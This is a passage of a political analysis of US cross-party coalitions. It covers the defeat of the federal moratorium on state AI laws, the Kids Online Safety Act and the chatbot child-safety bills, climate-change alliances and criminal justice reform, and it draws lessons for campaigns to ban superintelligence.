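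The institute is not neutral on preemption, having publicly warned against it several times, and Toscano and Stone write that Republican leaders had tried to "jam" it into must-pass bills. They say they tried to word their questions neutrally, and some respondents complained that the survey favoured the AI industry. But the question that produced the 62% figure, as they describe it, doesn't offer a single national standard as an alternative. A larger share, about 80%, wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harms to children. Many voters may care more about having rules than about which level of government writes them.

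Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment in which they told each respondent about a Democratic or Republican candidate who held one of three positions, including support for limits on state AI regulation. Respondents then said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, both parties' voters reacted very badly to a Republican who backed such limits. Republican candidates in other states did not face this reaction. Nationally, Republicans were fairly neutral, while Democrats were strongly opposed.

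These results help explain why governors of conservative states fought the moratorium, although the survey came six months after the vote. They also show that preemption had already begun to divide voters by party, at least in how they judged candidates. The institute goes too far in claiming that no pro-AI position wins votes, since it also reports that Republicans in Democratic states favoured Republican candidates who supported preemption. Toscano and Stone also acknowledge that people's predictions about their own votes are unreliable.

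### Did the coalition cause the defeat?

Most of the votes that mattered came from ordinary partisanship. Democrats were already fighting the budget bill, so they had good reason to oppose a clause inside it. A political consultant who advised the moratorium's opponents told Obsolete that the industry had miscalculated by attaching the clause to Trump's signature bill, because this made it harder for national Democrats to side with the companies against regulation. With Democrats already opposed, the coalition needed only four Republicans.

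Federalism gave those Republicans a respectable reason to rebel. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* treats the dispute as partly about the balance between national and local authority. State officials had laws to defend, and Blackburn could point to Tennessee's ELVIS Act. The 17 Republican governors who wrote to oppose the ban on state laws would probably not have done so if Congress had proposed weakening a federal AI rule instead.

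But the federalism argument alone was not enough to keep Blackburn opposed, because the governors, the attorneys general and her own state's officials had made it before she agreed to the compromise. If the other three Republican opponents had stood firm without her, they and the Democrats would have had 50 votes, and a tie would have left the clause in the bill. The new developments between Sunday night and Monday night were the legal analysis, the campaign that used it, and the pressure from Bannon and Davis. So the coalition probably decided the outcome in the Senate.

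Lawyers in the coalition who worked on AI showed that the exemptions were weak, and conservatives whose opinion Blackburn valued made it risky for her to ignore the problem. Davis later claimed much of the credit for himself and Bannon, and he had an obvious reason to do so. Blackburn gave the faulty wording as her reason, so nobody outside her office can say how much the conservatives' calls influenced her beyond the lawyers' analysis.

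The clause might also have died without any of this. Collins, Cramer or Scott could have supplied the missing vote. The bill then had to return to the House, where Greene had threatened to vote against it if it still contained the moratorium. The House passed the final version 218–214, so the bill would still have passed 217–215 if only Greene had switched, but a second switch would have produced a tie and defeated it. Van Beek expected Greene to face enormous pressure from Trump and party leaders if she became the last obstacle.

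Senate procedure helped both sides. Reconciliation meant the moratorium's supporters didn't need 60 votes, but it also let opponents force an overnight vote on removing the clause, when Republican leaders badly needed to finish the bill. The moratorium's later failure in the defence bill shows that these conditions weren't essential, though that attempt was easier to stop because a defence bill normally needs Democratic votes in the Senate.

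Trump's silence probably also helped. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) noted that he never said anything specific in public about the moratorium, although Cruz claimed that Trump had privately praised the compromise. Davis says he texted Trump to urge neutrality. Republicans could therefore oppose the clause without opposing their leader, and Huckabee Sanders celebrated its removal as a win for Trump's bill. Republicans who support a ban on superintelligence can't count on the president to stay quiet.

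Opposition from both parties also made it harder to present the fight as partisan. Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that Cruz, after losing, blamed China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups". He left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had also opposed the ban. Their public opposition gave Republican senators an easy answer to his charge, the kind of political cover campaigners hope for. Unlike most of the people on the superintelligence list, these Republicans held office and had their own voters.

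A federal ban on superintelligence would be much harder to pass. Four Republicans could remove a clause from a bill moving under simple-majority rules, but a ban would need at least seven Republican votes in the new Senate even if every Democrat supported it. Some of the conservatives who objected to the federal government overriding the states may also object to it policing data centres.

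## What does the Kids Online Safety Act show about such coalitions?

The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act, or KOSA, by 91 to 3 on 30 July 2024, but it never became law. The bill would require social media companies to take reasonable care to keep their products from harming children. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who later helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws, have sponsored versions of it since 2022. KOSA is a harder test for a cross-ideological coalition than the moratorium was, because its supporters have to agree on new rules, not just on removing a clause.

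### What the bill would require

A *duty of care* is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Manufacturers already owe one to the people who use their products. KOSA would impose a similar duty on social media platforms, requiring them to use "reasonable care" to avoid harming minors (MediaPost, *Senate Panel Advances Kids Safety Bills*, 2026). The harms include eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety (Roll Call, *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide*, 2026), as well as substance abuse and sexual exploitation (Birnbaum, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, 2026).

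Suppose a 14-year-old lingers on dieting videos, and a platform's system recommends more extreme ones every night. Under KOSA, a regulator could ask whether the company took reasonable care to prevent this when it designed the system. The regulator would not have to show that any of the videos was illegal, and most wouldn't be. Supporters think the bill would be ineffective without this duty of care, while critics see the duty as a way to regulate legal speech.

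Other parts of the bill are more specific. Platforms would have to offer minors safeguards against features that encourage "compulsive usage", turn on the most restrictive setting by default, and let minors opt out of personalised algorithms (Roll Call's *Social media debate shaken up by Meta settlement* (2026)). These rules would cover only users a platform "knows" are minors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, would enforce the bill. Under a February 2024 revision, state attorneys general could enforce the specific rules but not the duty of care.

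### How the sponsors kept both parties on board

Blumenthal and Blackburn came to the bill through the Senate's consumer protection subcommittee, where they were the senior Democrat and Republican in 2021. That year the subcommittee heard from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who had disclosed internal research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls. The two senators introduced KOSA the following February. Senators with doubts about the bill could then raise them with a sponsor from their own party. Both sponsors also held office, unlike the best-known political signatories of the superintelligence statement.

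Bereaved parents became the bill's most effective advocates. Kristin Bride, whose teenage son Carson died by suicide after being bullied on anonymous messaging apps, testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in February 2023. At a hearing in January 2024, parents held up photographs of their dead children behind Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who turned round and apologised to them. Campaigners were still using such pictures in February 2026, when an installation in Los Angeles displayed images of 50 dead children on giant smartphones. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) includes a photograph of the installation.

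The parents were persuasive for reasons that had little to do with party, and most of the public didn't know how they voted. They knew what had happened to their children, and testifying about it in public was painful. Both fit Lupia and McCubbins's account of when listeners believe a speaker. But a parent can be a good witness to a harm without knowing which rule would have prevented it.

The sponsors then changed the text to answer one group of critics at a time. House leaders did much the same with a rival bill, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act.

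| Date and bill | Critics | Change | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2024, KOSA | LGBTQ groups | Tied the duty of care to design features and left its enforcement to the FTC | Several groups dropped their opposition |
| December 2024, KOSA | Conservatives worried about free speech | Barred enforcement based on the viewpoint of users' speech | Elon Musk backed the bill, but the House did not vote on it |
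| June 2026, KIDS Act | House Democrats | Added privacy rules and let states pass stricter laws | The bill passed the House, but KOSA's sponsors rejected it |

The LGBTQ groups had feared that a conservative attorney general would sue platforms for showing teenagers material about gender identity, on the grounds that it made them depressed. Blackburn added to this fear in a video that circulated in September 2023, in which she named protecting children from transgender influence as a priority for conservatives and then brought up KOSA. Her office denied that the two were connected. After the sponsors narrowed the duty of care and took away the attorneys general's power to enforce it, GLAAD, the Human Rights Campaign, the Trevor Project and others said they would no longer oppose the bill. When the sponsors announced these changes, they also announced enough new co-sponsors to bring the total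 above the 60 needed to end debate.

That concession protected the groups less than it seemed to, because it replaced the risk of a lawsuit from any hostile attorney general with the risk of a hostile FTC. An amendment about who enforces a law can reassure people only as long as they trust the enforcer, and in March 2025 Trump dismissed the agency's two Democratic commissioners.

The sponsors worked out the December 2024 changes with X, Musk's social media company. Musk was then close to the president-elect, so he was about as well placed as any private citizen to reassure Republicans. House Speaker Mike Johnson said he supported the bill's aims but still worried about its effect on free speech, and he did not bring it to a vote. Each amendment won over some of the people it was meant for, but not the person who controlled the bill's next step.

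### Opponents with little else in common

The opposition to KOSA crossed party lines too. In November 2022 more than 90 organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, signed a letter against it. The three senators who voted no in July 2024 were the Republicans Rand Paul and Mike Lee and the Democrat Ron Wyden. Wyden feared that a future administration could use the bill against services that offer encryption, or to suppress information for gay and transgender teenagers. Paul asked whether platforms would have to hide material about climate change, since it makes many young people anxious. Some anti-abortion campaigners feared that officials would treat their material as harmful.

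These critics all argue roughly that a platform can't tell which of its millions of posts might worsen a teenager's anxiety, and that the government may take it to court if it guesses wrong. Because hiding a whole subject costs less than defending each post, they expect a cautious company to hide a lot of harmless or useful material, such as advice from people who have recovered from an eating disorder.

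KOSA's supporters reply that the duty concerns design, and that teenagers could still search for anything under the bill. This is a good answer for features such as late-night notifications. It is weaker for recommendations, because the Supreme Court indicated in July 2024 that a platform's choices about what to show in its main feed can be protected speech. The critics' case is therefore strongest on anxiety and depression, which almost any upsetting subject might worsen, and weakest on sexual exploitation.

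The bills also raise privacy concerns. Neither KOSA nor the KIDS Act explicitly requires platforms to check ages, but Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, quoted in Roll Call on the KIDS Act, expects companies to do so anyway to avoid liability. They would probably use driving licences, passports or facial scans, and would have to check adults as well as children.

The technology industry makes some of the same arguments. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a trade group, told Birnbaum that KOSA would give "federal bureaucrats a bigger say over what kids can read". NetChoice has a commercial motive, but the ACLU would probably object to the bill even if no company did. Conservative media also made this argument. In *Rand Paul Blocks Bipartisan Senate Push to Fast-Track Federal Online Censorship Legislation*, Charles (2026) called the bill censorship on Townhall, even though Republicans had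 written half of it.

These opponents share a fear that the other side could end up running the regulator. A list of supporters from both parties doesn't address that fear, because it can't show who will enforce the law ten years later. A ban on superintelligence would raise the same problem, since people on the left and right could both imagine its inspectors answering to a president they distrust.

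### Stuck between the chambers

| Date | Step | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2022 | Blumenthal and Blackburn introduce KOSA | None |
| July 2022 | Senate Commerce Committee approves it | Unanimous |
| July 2023 | The committee approves a second version | Voice vote |
| 30 July 2024 | Senate passes it with a children's privacy bill | 91–3 |
| September 2024 | House committee approves a weaker version | Voice vote |
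| May 2025 | Sponsors reintroduce KOSA in the new Congress | None |
| March 2026 | House committee approves the KIDS Act | Party line |
| 29 June 2026 | House passes a compromise version of the KIDS Act | 267–117 |
| 5 August 2026 | Senate Commerce Committee approves KOSA | Unanimous |
| Just before the October 2026 recess | Blumenthal asks the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent | Paul objects |

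The KIDS Act leaves out the duty of care. It would instead require platforms to have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against a shorter list of harms, namely threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and deceptive financial practices. Eating disorders, depression and anxiety are not on that list, so the bill's harm rules would not help the girl with the dieting videos. Roll Call reports that the drafters omitted the duty partly because they doubted it would survive in court.

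The bill began as a Republican package of 12 smaller measures, which the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved on a party-line vote in March 2026. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman, then reached a deal with Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat. The deal added privacy protections for minors and a register of data brokers, the companies that trade in personal information. It also let states pass stricter laws, including laws with a duty of care. House leaders used a fast procedure that requires support from two-thirds of those voting, and the bill passed with 11 votes more than it needed. Republicans held about half the seats, so dozens of Democrats must have voted for it.

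Blumenthal had already called the revised text "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). Blackburn would not support a bill without the duty of care. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that the House bill would help companies get lawsuits dismissed, though Pallone called the bill "a floor, not the ceiling". Child-safety advocates were also divided. Fifteen children's and medical groups endorsed the House bill, while the National Center on Sexual Exploitation organised a briefing against it.

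KOSA's sponsors also differed over what to concede to get it passed, which could have split them even though they agreed completely on the duty of care. Blackburn was working with the White House on a package that would combine the bill with age verification, protection against deepfakes and the preemption of some state AI laws. She had tried something similar in June 2025, when she briefly accepted a shorter moratorium. Blumenthal wanted to stop the White House from "forming an alliance with Big Tech".

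The Senate Commerce Committee voted in August to send KOSA to the floor. *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) noted that lawmakers would still have to settle their differences with the House, and they had not done so by October. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported that members of both chambers regarded the duty of care as a red line but took opposing positions on it.

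After the midterms, attention moved to narrower measures. According to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026), senators hoped to use the annual defence bill to pass a proposal by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Durbin that would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms. KOSA entered December 2026 with a unanimous committee vote but no agreed text. If Congress did not pass it before the session ended in early January, it would expire and its sponsors would have to start again.

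The states got further without Congress. In August 2026 Meta settled with 52 attorneys general, agreeing to pay up to $18 billion, verify ages, and give teenagers a default two-hour limit on Facebook and Instagram. The settlement imposes no duty of care, covers only Meta, and lasts ten years, but its age checks are stricter than either bill would require. The parents' stories and the companies' internal documents probably carried more weight in court than in Congress.

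### Chatbot bills on the same model

Senators applied KOSA's approach to AI chatbots almost unchanged. At a hearing in September 2025, Megan Garcia testified that a Character.AI companion chatbot had manipulated and sexually groomed her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, before his suicide. Senator Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act the next month and spoke of Setzer when the Judiciary Committee took it up, K-12 Dive reported. Parents were in the room when the committee approved the bill on 30 April 2026, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The vote was 22–0, despite what Hawley called a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry" in Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*.

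Other senators wrote their own versions, each with one Republican and one Democrat in the lead.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main rules | First step in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GUARD Act | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | No AI companions for minors; criminal penalties for sexual content or encouraging suicide | Committee approval in April |
| CHATBOT Act | Ted Cruz (R), Brian Schatz (D) | Parents can set time limits and privacy settings and turn off notifications | Introduction in April |
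| SAFE KIDS Act | John Curtis (R), Adam Schiff (D) | Federal framework for safety, privacy and parental control | Introduction in June |
| Kim–Husted bill | Andy Kim (D), Jon Husted (R) | Parental safeguards; no romantic interaction with children or encouragement of self-harm | Introduction in July |

The GUARD Act also requires chatbots to disclose to users that they are not human and have no professional credentials. Its other early sponsors were Republican Katie Britt and Democrats Mark Warner and Chris Murphy (Senator Mark Warner's office, *Warner Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children*, 2026). The SAFE KIDS Act responds to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). The bill described in News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill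 to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) has much the same purpose.

In 2025 Cruz led the fight to stop states from regulating AI, but a year later he was sponsoring federal rules for chatbots. The package his committee approved in August 2026 would require "family accounts" through which parents manage a child's use of chatbots. Evidently a politician can favour light regulation of AI in general and still want to be seen protecting children from it.

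Senator Richard Blumenthal himself drew the comparison with social media. "I'm done with 'trust us'," he told the committee, according to his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*. He warned that the companies would keep fighting with "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" and that senators would hear a lot about the First Amendment.

The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill* reported that civil liberties and privacy groups had already criticised the GUARD Act's language as too broad. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, the think tank analyst Alex Ambrose (2026) makes the fullest case against copying the earlier approach. Ambrose accepts that children's suicides show a need for rules, but argues that age checks for everyone and outright bans worked badly for social media and would work badly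 for chatbots too. Ambrose would rather have parents mark a child's device once, so that apps can check for the mark without collecting anyone's identity documents. That would meet much of the privacy objection, though it relies on parents to set it up.

States are moving faster here as well, with nearly 100 chatbot bills by Ambrose's count. Companies have learned to take part in the drafting. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that they are trying to word state safety rules so that some of their main products are exempt. A coalition that needs a visible corporate villain may struggle when companies offer to help write the laws.

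### What carries over to catastrophic risk

Campaigners against superintelligence have some of the advantages that KOSA's supporters had. They face rich, widely distrusted companies, often the same ones, and their allies include several of the same senators, who are used to working together. A ban on building superintelligence would probably also meet less resistance from free-speech groups, because it would restrict what companies may build without making anyone judge what teenagers may read. The main objection would be that China might build it first, a concern that hardly came up in the debate over KOSA.

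Unlike child-safety campaigns, campaigns about superintelligence have no victims who can testify. Garcia can tell a committee what a chatbot wrote to her son, but nobody has lost a child to a superintelligence, and by the time someone has, a hearing might be too late to help. The nearest substitutes are researchers who resign from AI companies in protest. They know the subject and have given something up to speak, but they are offering a forecast, and a sceptical senator can find another expert with a different one.

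Hawley and Blumenthal began in 2023 with a broad framework for testing and overseeing AI, and Blumenthal says the GUARD Act resulted directly from that work. The act, which deals with children, got a 22–0 vote in committee. But the broader oversight of advanced AI, where the danger is mostly in the future, has had no comparable vote.

Some campaigners hope that child-safety laws will make legislators more willing to regulate AI more strictly later. They may be right, because senators who have resisted one lobbying campaign might be less afraid of the next. But the GUARD Act would still let a company train any AI system, however powerful, as long as it kept children away from the companion version. Congress could also pass such a bill and feel it had dealt with AI.

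The remedies also differ in scale. A platform could comply with KOSA and stay in business with different default settings, but a company whose whole plan is to build superintelligence could not survive a ban on it. Campaigners should expect such a company to fight much harder than Meta did over a duty of care.

### What 91 votes were worth

The Senate votes had no legal effect after January 2025, when that Congress ended and the bill expired. They did not oblige the House to act, and the Speaker, who decides what the House votes on, does not depend on senators for his job. Voting yes also carried fairly little political risk. House Republican leaders were already voicing doubts in July 2024, so a senator could please parents who supported the bill, knowing that it might never affect technology companies.

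KOSA had real support in the Senate. In June 2026, Roll Call counted 76 co-sponsors for the Senate bill, and John Thune, the majority leader, had joined them when the sponsors reintroduced it. This is a much stronger signatory list than campaigners on AI risk have, because everyone on it can vote on the demand. It still did not get KOSA to the floor before the October recess. Blumenthal had to ask for unanimous consent, which any one senator can refuse, and Paul refused it. The ordinary route takes 60 votes, which the co-sponsors could have supplied, and several days of the Senate's time, which they evidently had not persuaded Thune to give them. Senators give up almost nothing by co-sponsoring a bill, but Thune would have had to take the floor time from some other bill.

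Like KOSA, a bill to let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves died in the House after passing the Senate. No senator objected when it passed in July 2024. The Senate passed it again in January 2026, but by mid-November the House had still not taken it up, Mollenkamp reports. The Take It Down Act did become law, in May 2025, after the House approved it by 409–2. It requires platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of a complaint. It also had sympathetic young victims and a sponsor from each party, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. But it was narrower than KOSA, and Melania Trump campaigned for it. We can't tell from one success which difference mattered more, though her support probably helped with a Republican Speaker.

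The Senate's 91–3 vote for KOSA may have helped indirectly. House leaders who let the bill die in 2024 felt they had to pass something in 2026, and such a large majority makes it harder to argue that nothing needs doing. Social media companies' court defeats in New Mexico and California added to the pressure, so the vote was at most part of the reason.

The coalition has done rather well at keeping the issue out of party conflict. After almost five years, Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal are still on one side and Representatives Guthrie and Pallone are on the other, so the dispute is far more between the chambers than between the parties. KOSA stalled even though it avoided polarization, which is evidence against the theory that polarization is what stalls legislation.

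KOSA may remain stuck in the House even after Democrats take control in January 2027. Pallone, as the committee's senior Democrat, would normally become its chairman, and he negotiated the bill that lacks a duty of care. Changing his mind would now help KOSA's supporters more than winning over the three senators who voted no.

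## Did earlier cross-party alliances keep their issue out of party conflict?

Cross-party alliances did not keep climate change out of party conflict, although the best-known attempts came too late to be a fair test. An alliance on criminal justice was more successful. It helped pass a major federal law that has survived even though many Republicans later stopped defending it.

### Pelosi and Gingrich on a love seat

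In April 2008 Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic speaker of the House, filmed a television advertisement with Newt Gingrich, a Republican who had been speaker in the 1990s. According to PolitiFact, they admitted that they didn't always agree, but Gingrich said they did agree that "our country must take action to address climate change".

The Alliance for Climate Protection, a non-profit founded by former vice president Al Gore, made the advertisement for its $300 million "We" campaign. Time reported that another ad in the series put the televangelist Pat Robertson on a couch with the liberal minister Al Sharpton. According to Inter Press Service, the pairs were meant to show that the threat was serious enough to unite leaders who disagreed about almost everything else. Campaigners on AI risk hoped that Steve Bannon and Susan Rice would show much the same thing.

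The two sides agreed on less than their joint ad suggested. Davis (2011) reports in *How Gingrich Landed on Love Seat With Pelosi* that Gingrich accepted Gore's invitation but then wrote that appearing with Pelosi was "simply too problematic" and suggested Senator John Kerry instead. Gingrich's staff refused to let him call climate change a "crisis" or say "We need new laws". They were still negotiating the script with Gore's staff at midnight on the day of the shoot.

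The Center for Effective Government's *Grassroots Lobbying Campaign on Climate Bill Runs into FEC Rules* notes that the Alliance ran the advertisement while the Senate was considering the Climate Security Act, a bill to cut carbon emissions. About a month later, Gingrich's political group launched a campaign called "Drill Here, Drill Now, Pay Less" to block the bill. He could do this without contradicting the advertisement because he had agreed to "action" but never to a law.

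Newt Gingrich was still defending his 2008 global warming advertisement with Nancy Pelosi to conservative bloggers in April 2010, according to NewsBusters' *Newt Still Defends Global Warming Commercial with Pelosi* (2010). He disowned it in November 2011, when he was running for the Republican presidential nomination, and called it the "dumbest single thing" he had done in years. His rivals used it against him. Ron Paul put an excerpt in a video accusing him of "serial hypocrisy". When a voter asked Mitt Romney about global warming, he began, "I'm not planning on cutting an ad with Nancy Pelosi", and the crowd applauded, according to ABC News' *Romney Jabs Newt Over 2008 Global Warming Ad* (2011).

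Romney's joke was much more about Pelosi than about the climate. If Gingrich had said the same words alone, the clip would have been much less useful to his opponents. The endorsement experiments don't measure this drawback of joint appearances, because nobody in them has to run in a primary three years later. Other Republicans could also see what had happened to Gingrich.

### An economists' statement with signers from both parties

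In January 2019, 45 economists published a statement in *The Wall Street Journal* calling for a tax on carbon emissions. The tax would rise every year, replace "cumbersome regulations", and return all the revenue to Americans as equal rebates, called carbon dividends. According to Harnish's *Taxing Away the Problem* (2019), the original signers included 27 Nobel laureates and four former chairs of the Federal Reserve. The Climate Leadership Council's *Economists' Statement on Carbon Dividends* also lists 15 former chairs of the Council of Economic Advisers, who had served presidents of both parties.

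According to Yale Daily News, more than 50 Yale students helped the council build a database of every academic economist in the country, and the former Federal Reserve chair Janet Yellen helped recruit more signatories from it. Within about a month the list had 3,333 names.

The economists' five carbon tax recommendations were much more specific than a call for "action", and the signers knew the subject. Kaufman (2019), in *Leading Economists Offer 5 Carbon Tax Recommendations*, judged that three and a half of the five were basic principles of economics. But few voters could say which president a former economic adviser had worked for, so the list of signers probably did little to show them that left and right agreed.

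The signers also had little power over Republicans in office, and Congress has not passed a carbon tax. The proposal came from a 2017 plan by Republican elder statesmen, including the former secretaries of state James Baker and George Shultz. National Geographic warned at the time that the plan would struggle to win over the Republicans who ran the White House and Congress. Even on Shultz's own campus, The Stanford Daily's *Statement backing Stanford professor's carbon tax proposal garners record-setting support from economists* (2019) found critics among both the student Democrats and the College Republicans.

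### What happened to the partisan gap

The polling firm Gallup has asked Americans since 1997 when the effects of global warming will begin. The table shows the shares who said the effects had already begun. The 2001 and 2010 figures come from the polls that McCright and Dunlap (2011) analysed.

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 | 46% | 47% | −1 point |
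| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 points |
| March 2008 | 76% | 41% | 35 points |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 points |
| 2017 | 73% | 41% | 32 points |
| 2018 | 82% | 34% | 48 points |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 points |

Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S* reports that 61% of all Americans gave this answer in both 2008 and 2026. Over those 18 years, the parties moved another 19 points apart. There is a similar gap on what the government should do. In 2026, 87% of Democrats but 31% of Republicans told Pew Research Center (2026) that the government was doing too little.

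Small changes in the table don't mean much. Gallup (2018) interviewed only 1,041 people that year, and only some were Democrats or Republicans. The increase in the gap between the parties from 48 points to 54 after the economists' statement could easily be sampling error. It doesn't show that the statement widened the gap, but the statement clearly did not bring the parties together.

The 2008 advertisement is a poor test of whether an alliance can prevent a party divide, because the divide already existed. Gallup finished that year's interviews on 9 March, weeks before Gingrich and Pelosi appeared together, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans was already 35 points. Dunlap traces its growth in *Climate-Change Views*. From the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, Democratic voters were typically only about ten points more likely than Republicans to support environmental spending. Members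 of Congress divided first, noticeably so after Republicans took the House in 1994. Conservative commentators then attacked both the science and the proposed remedies, especially after governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol on emissions in 1997, and Republican voters followed. Carmines and Stimson found that politicians also divided before voters on race.

Environmental protection stayed roughly nonpartisan among voters for two decades, and then global warming became a party issue over about a decade. A small partisan gap on AI would therefore be weak evidence that the issue will stay out of party conflict.

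The opposition was also strong. In July 2008, three months after the filming, Americans for Prosperity started a "No Climate Tax Pledge". The group was founded by the Koch brothers, whose company had large oil and chemical interests. Politicians who signed promised not to spend money on climate change without equivalent tax cuts, according to Facing South's *NC lawmakers embrace Koch-backed pledge against climate action* (2013). By July 2013 the pledge had 411 signers. They included 76 of the 85 Republicans first elected to the House in 2010, according to *Koch Corruption*, a repost of a critical report on the Kochs' influence.

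The pledge was also a signatory list, and it was far better designed than the advertisement to influence Congress. Nearly everyone who signed it held or wanted office, and each had made a promise that a primary opponent could check.

*The Case for Climate Action*, a report by Senate Democrats' Special Committee on the Climate Crisis, puts more weight on money. It argues that bipartisan work on climate bills collapsed after *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that freed companies to spend without limit on elections, and cites Robert Inglis's primary defeat that year. The decision may help explain why Republican legislators retreated, but it can't explain why their voters had already moved by March 2008. Republicans also tend to live and work in places that depend on oil, gas and coal, so some would have had reason to resist climate bills even without any campaign.

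But timing and opposition don't fully explain the strategy's failure. The Republican presidential nominee in 2008, John McCain, had sponsored bills to limit carbon emissions, and Dunlap wondered whether McCain's voters would follow him. A nominee gives voters a far stronger cue than a retired speaker does. Two years later, the share of Republicans who thought warming had begun was 12 points lower. By then McCain had lost and a Democratic president had taken up the cause, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that one dissenter, however senior, can't stop a party's views from shifting when the rest of its leaders go the other way.

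The advertisement most likely came too late to prevent the parties from splitting on the issue and was too weak to reverse the split. Nobody knows whether the same pairing would have done better in 1996.

### Conservatives who wanted fewer people in prison

Criminal justice reformers started from a different position, because both parties had spent decades competing to look tough on crime. Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) called this "collusion" between the parties. A politician in either party who wanted shorter sentences had to break with that consensus but didn't have to side with the other party.

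Right on Crime, a conservative campaign that began in Texas in 2010, argued that prisons cost taxpayers too much and did too little to reduce crime. Gingrich also signed its statement of principles, this time on a list of fellow conservatives. The political scientist Steven Teles says in *Why Criminal Justice Reform Still Needs the Right* (Cato Unbound, 2016) that conservatives' change of mind was the main reason for optimism about reform. Texas, Georgia and Mississippi had all passed laws to rely less on prison, so Republicans in Congress could point to Republican states that had tried it.

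The formal left–right alliance came later, in February 2015, when seven organisations launched the Coalition for Public Safety. The ACLU, the Center for American Progress and the Leadership Conference Education Fund joined from the left, and Right on Crime, Americans for Tax Reform, FreedomWorks and the Faith & Freedom Coalition from the right. The coalition's launch release, *Leading Conservative, Progressive Groups Join Forces to Launch Nation's Largest Coalition* (2015), gives each partner's own reasons. Grover Norquist of Americans for Tax Reform talked about the cost to taxpayers, the Faith & Freedom Coalition about rehabilitation and families, and the Leadership Conference about the damage to Black, Latino and low-income communities. Marc Levin of Right on Crime acknowledged that the partners had "very real differences".

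Koch Industries was among the funders of this alliance, while the Koch network was organising politicians against climate action. This may be the most important difference between the two cases.

The Marshall Project's *Where Right Meets Left* (2015) observed that support from the right also gave liberals political cover. Democrats feared being called soft on crime, and they could now point to Norquist's support.

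The left–right alliance for criminal justice reform failed to pass its first big federal bill. Some Republicans wanted to add a provision requiring prosecutors to prove criminal intent for more offences, and Democrats thought this would make corporate crime harder to prosecute. By the end of the 2016 election campaign, the alliance was breaking up, according to The Marshall Project's *Can This Marriage Be Saved* (2017).

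The push for prison reform recovered after Trump took it up. The First Step Act of December 2018 expanded programmes to stop prisoners reoffending, let inmates earn earlier release through good behaviour, reduced some sentencing disparities, and banned the shackling of pregnant prisoners. The Hill's *The GOP was for these prison reforms before turning against them* notes that it received 87 votes in the Senate and 358 in the House, although many left-wing groups thought it too weak. Washington Monthly's *Criminal Justice Reform Isn't Dead* (2026) reports that Trump also pressed reluctant Senate leaders to hold the vote. The Kids Online Safety Act later lacked this kind of pressure. The coalition had helped make the First Step Act respectable among conservatives, but a Republican president got it onto the Senate floor.

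### What became of the alliance

Violent crime rose sharply in 2020, and some activists on the left called for defunding the police. By June 2023, Ron DeSantis, who had backed the First Step Act as a congressman, was promising to repeal it, and former vice president Mike Pence wanted to "rethink" it. Trump rarely mentioned it and was proposing the death penalty for drug dealers, Weigel (2023) reported in *Donald Trump used to brag about the First Step Act*. He had also concluded that the law never won him the Black voters he expected, according to the National Criminal Justice Association's *Three Years Later, Republicans Stop Touting First Step Act*.

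The cross-party alliance kept the parties together on sentencing reform while crime was low, but it couldn't keep crime itself out of party conflict once voters were afraid of it again.

But politicians retreated mostly in what they said, and Congress never repealed the act. The Brennan Center for Justice reports that more than 44,000 people had left federal prison under it within about five years, though attempts to extend it have stalled. In September 2026, under the president who had signed the act, the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a new office to carry it out.

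States also kept passing reforms, often with votes from both parties. Just Security counted 654 such laws between 2021 and 2025, including 115 in 2025, up from 96 in 2024. Some states passed harsher laws or repealed earlier reforms over the same period. The Vera Institute of Justice's *State-Level Criminal Justice Progress in 2026* counts 425 reform laws in 2026, but it appears to use a broader definition, so the higher count isn't evidence of a sudden surge.

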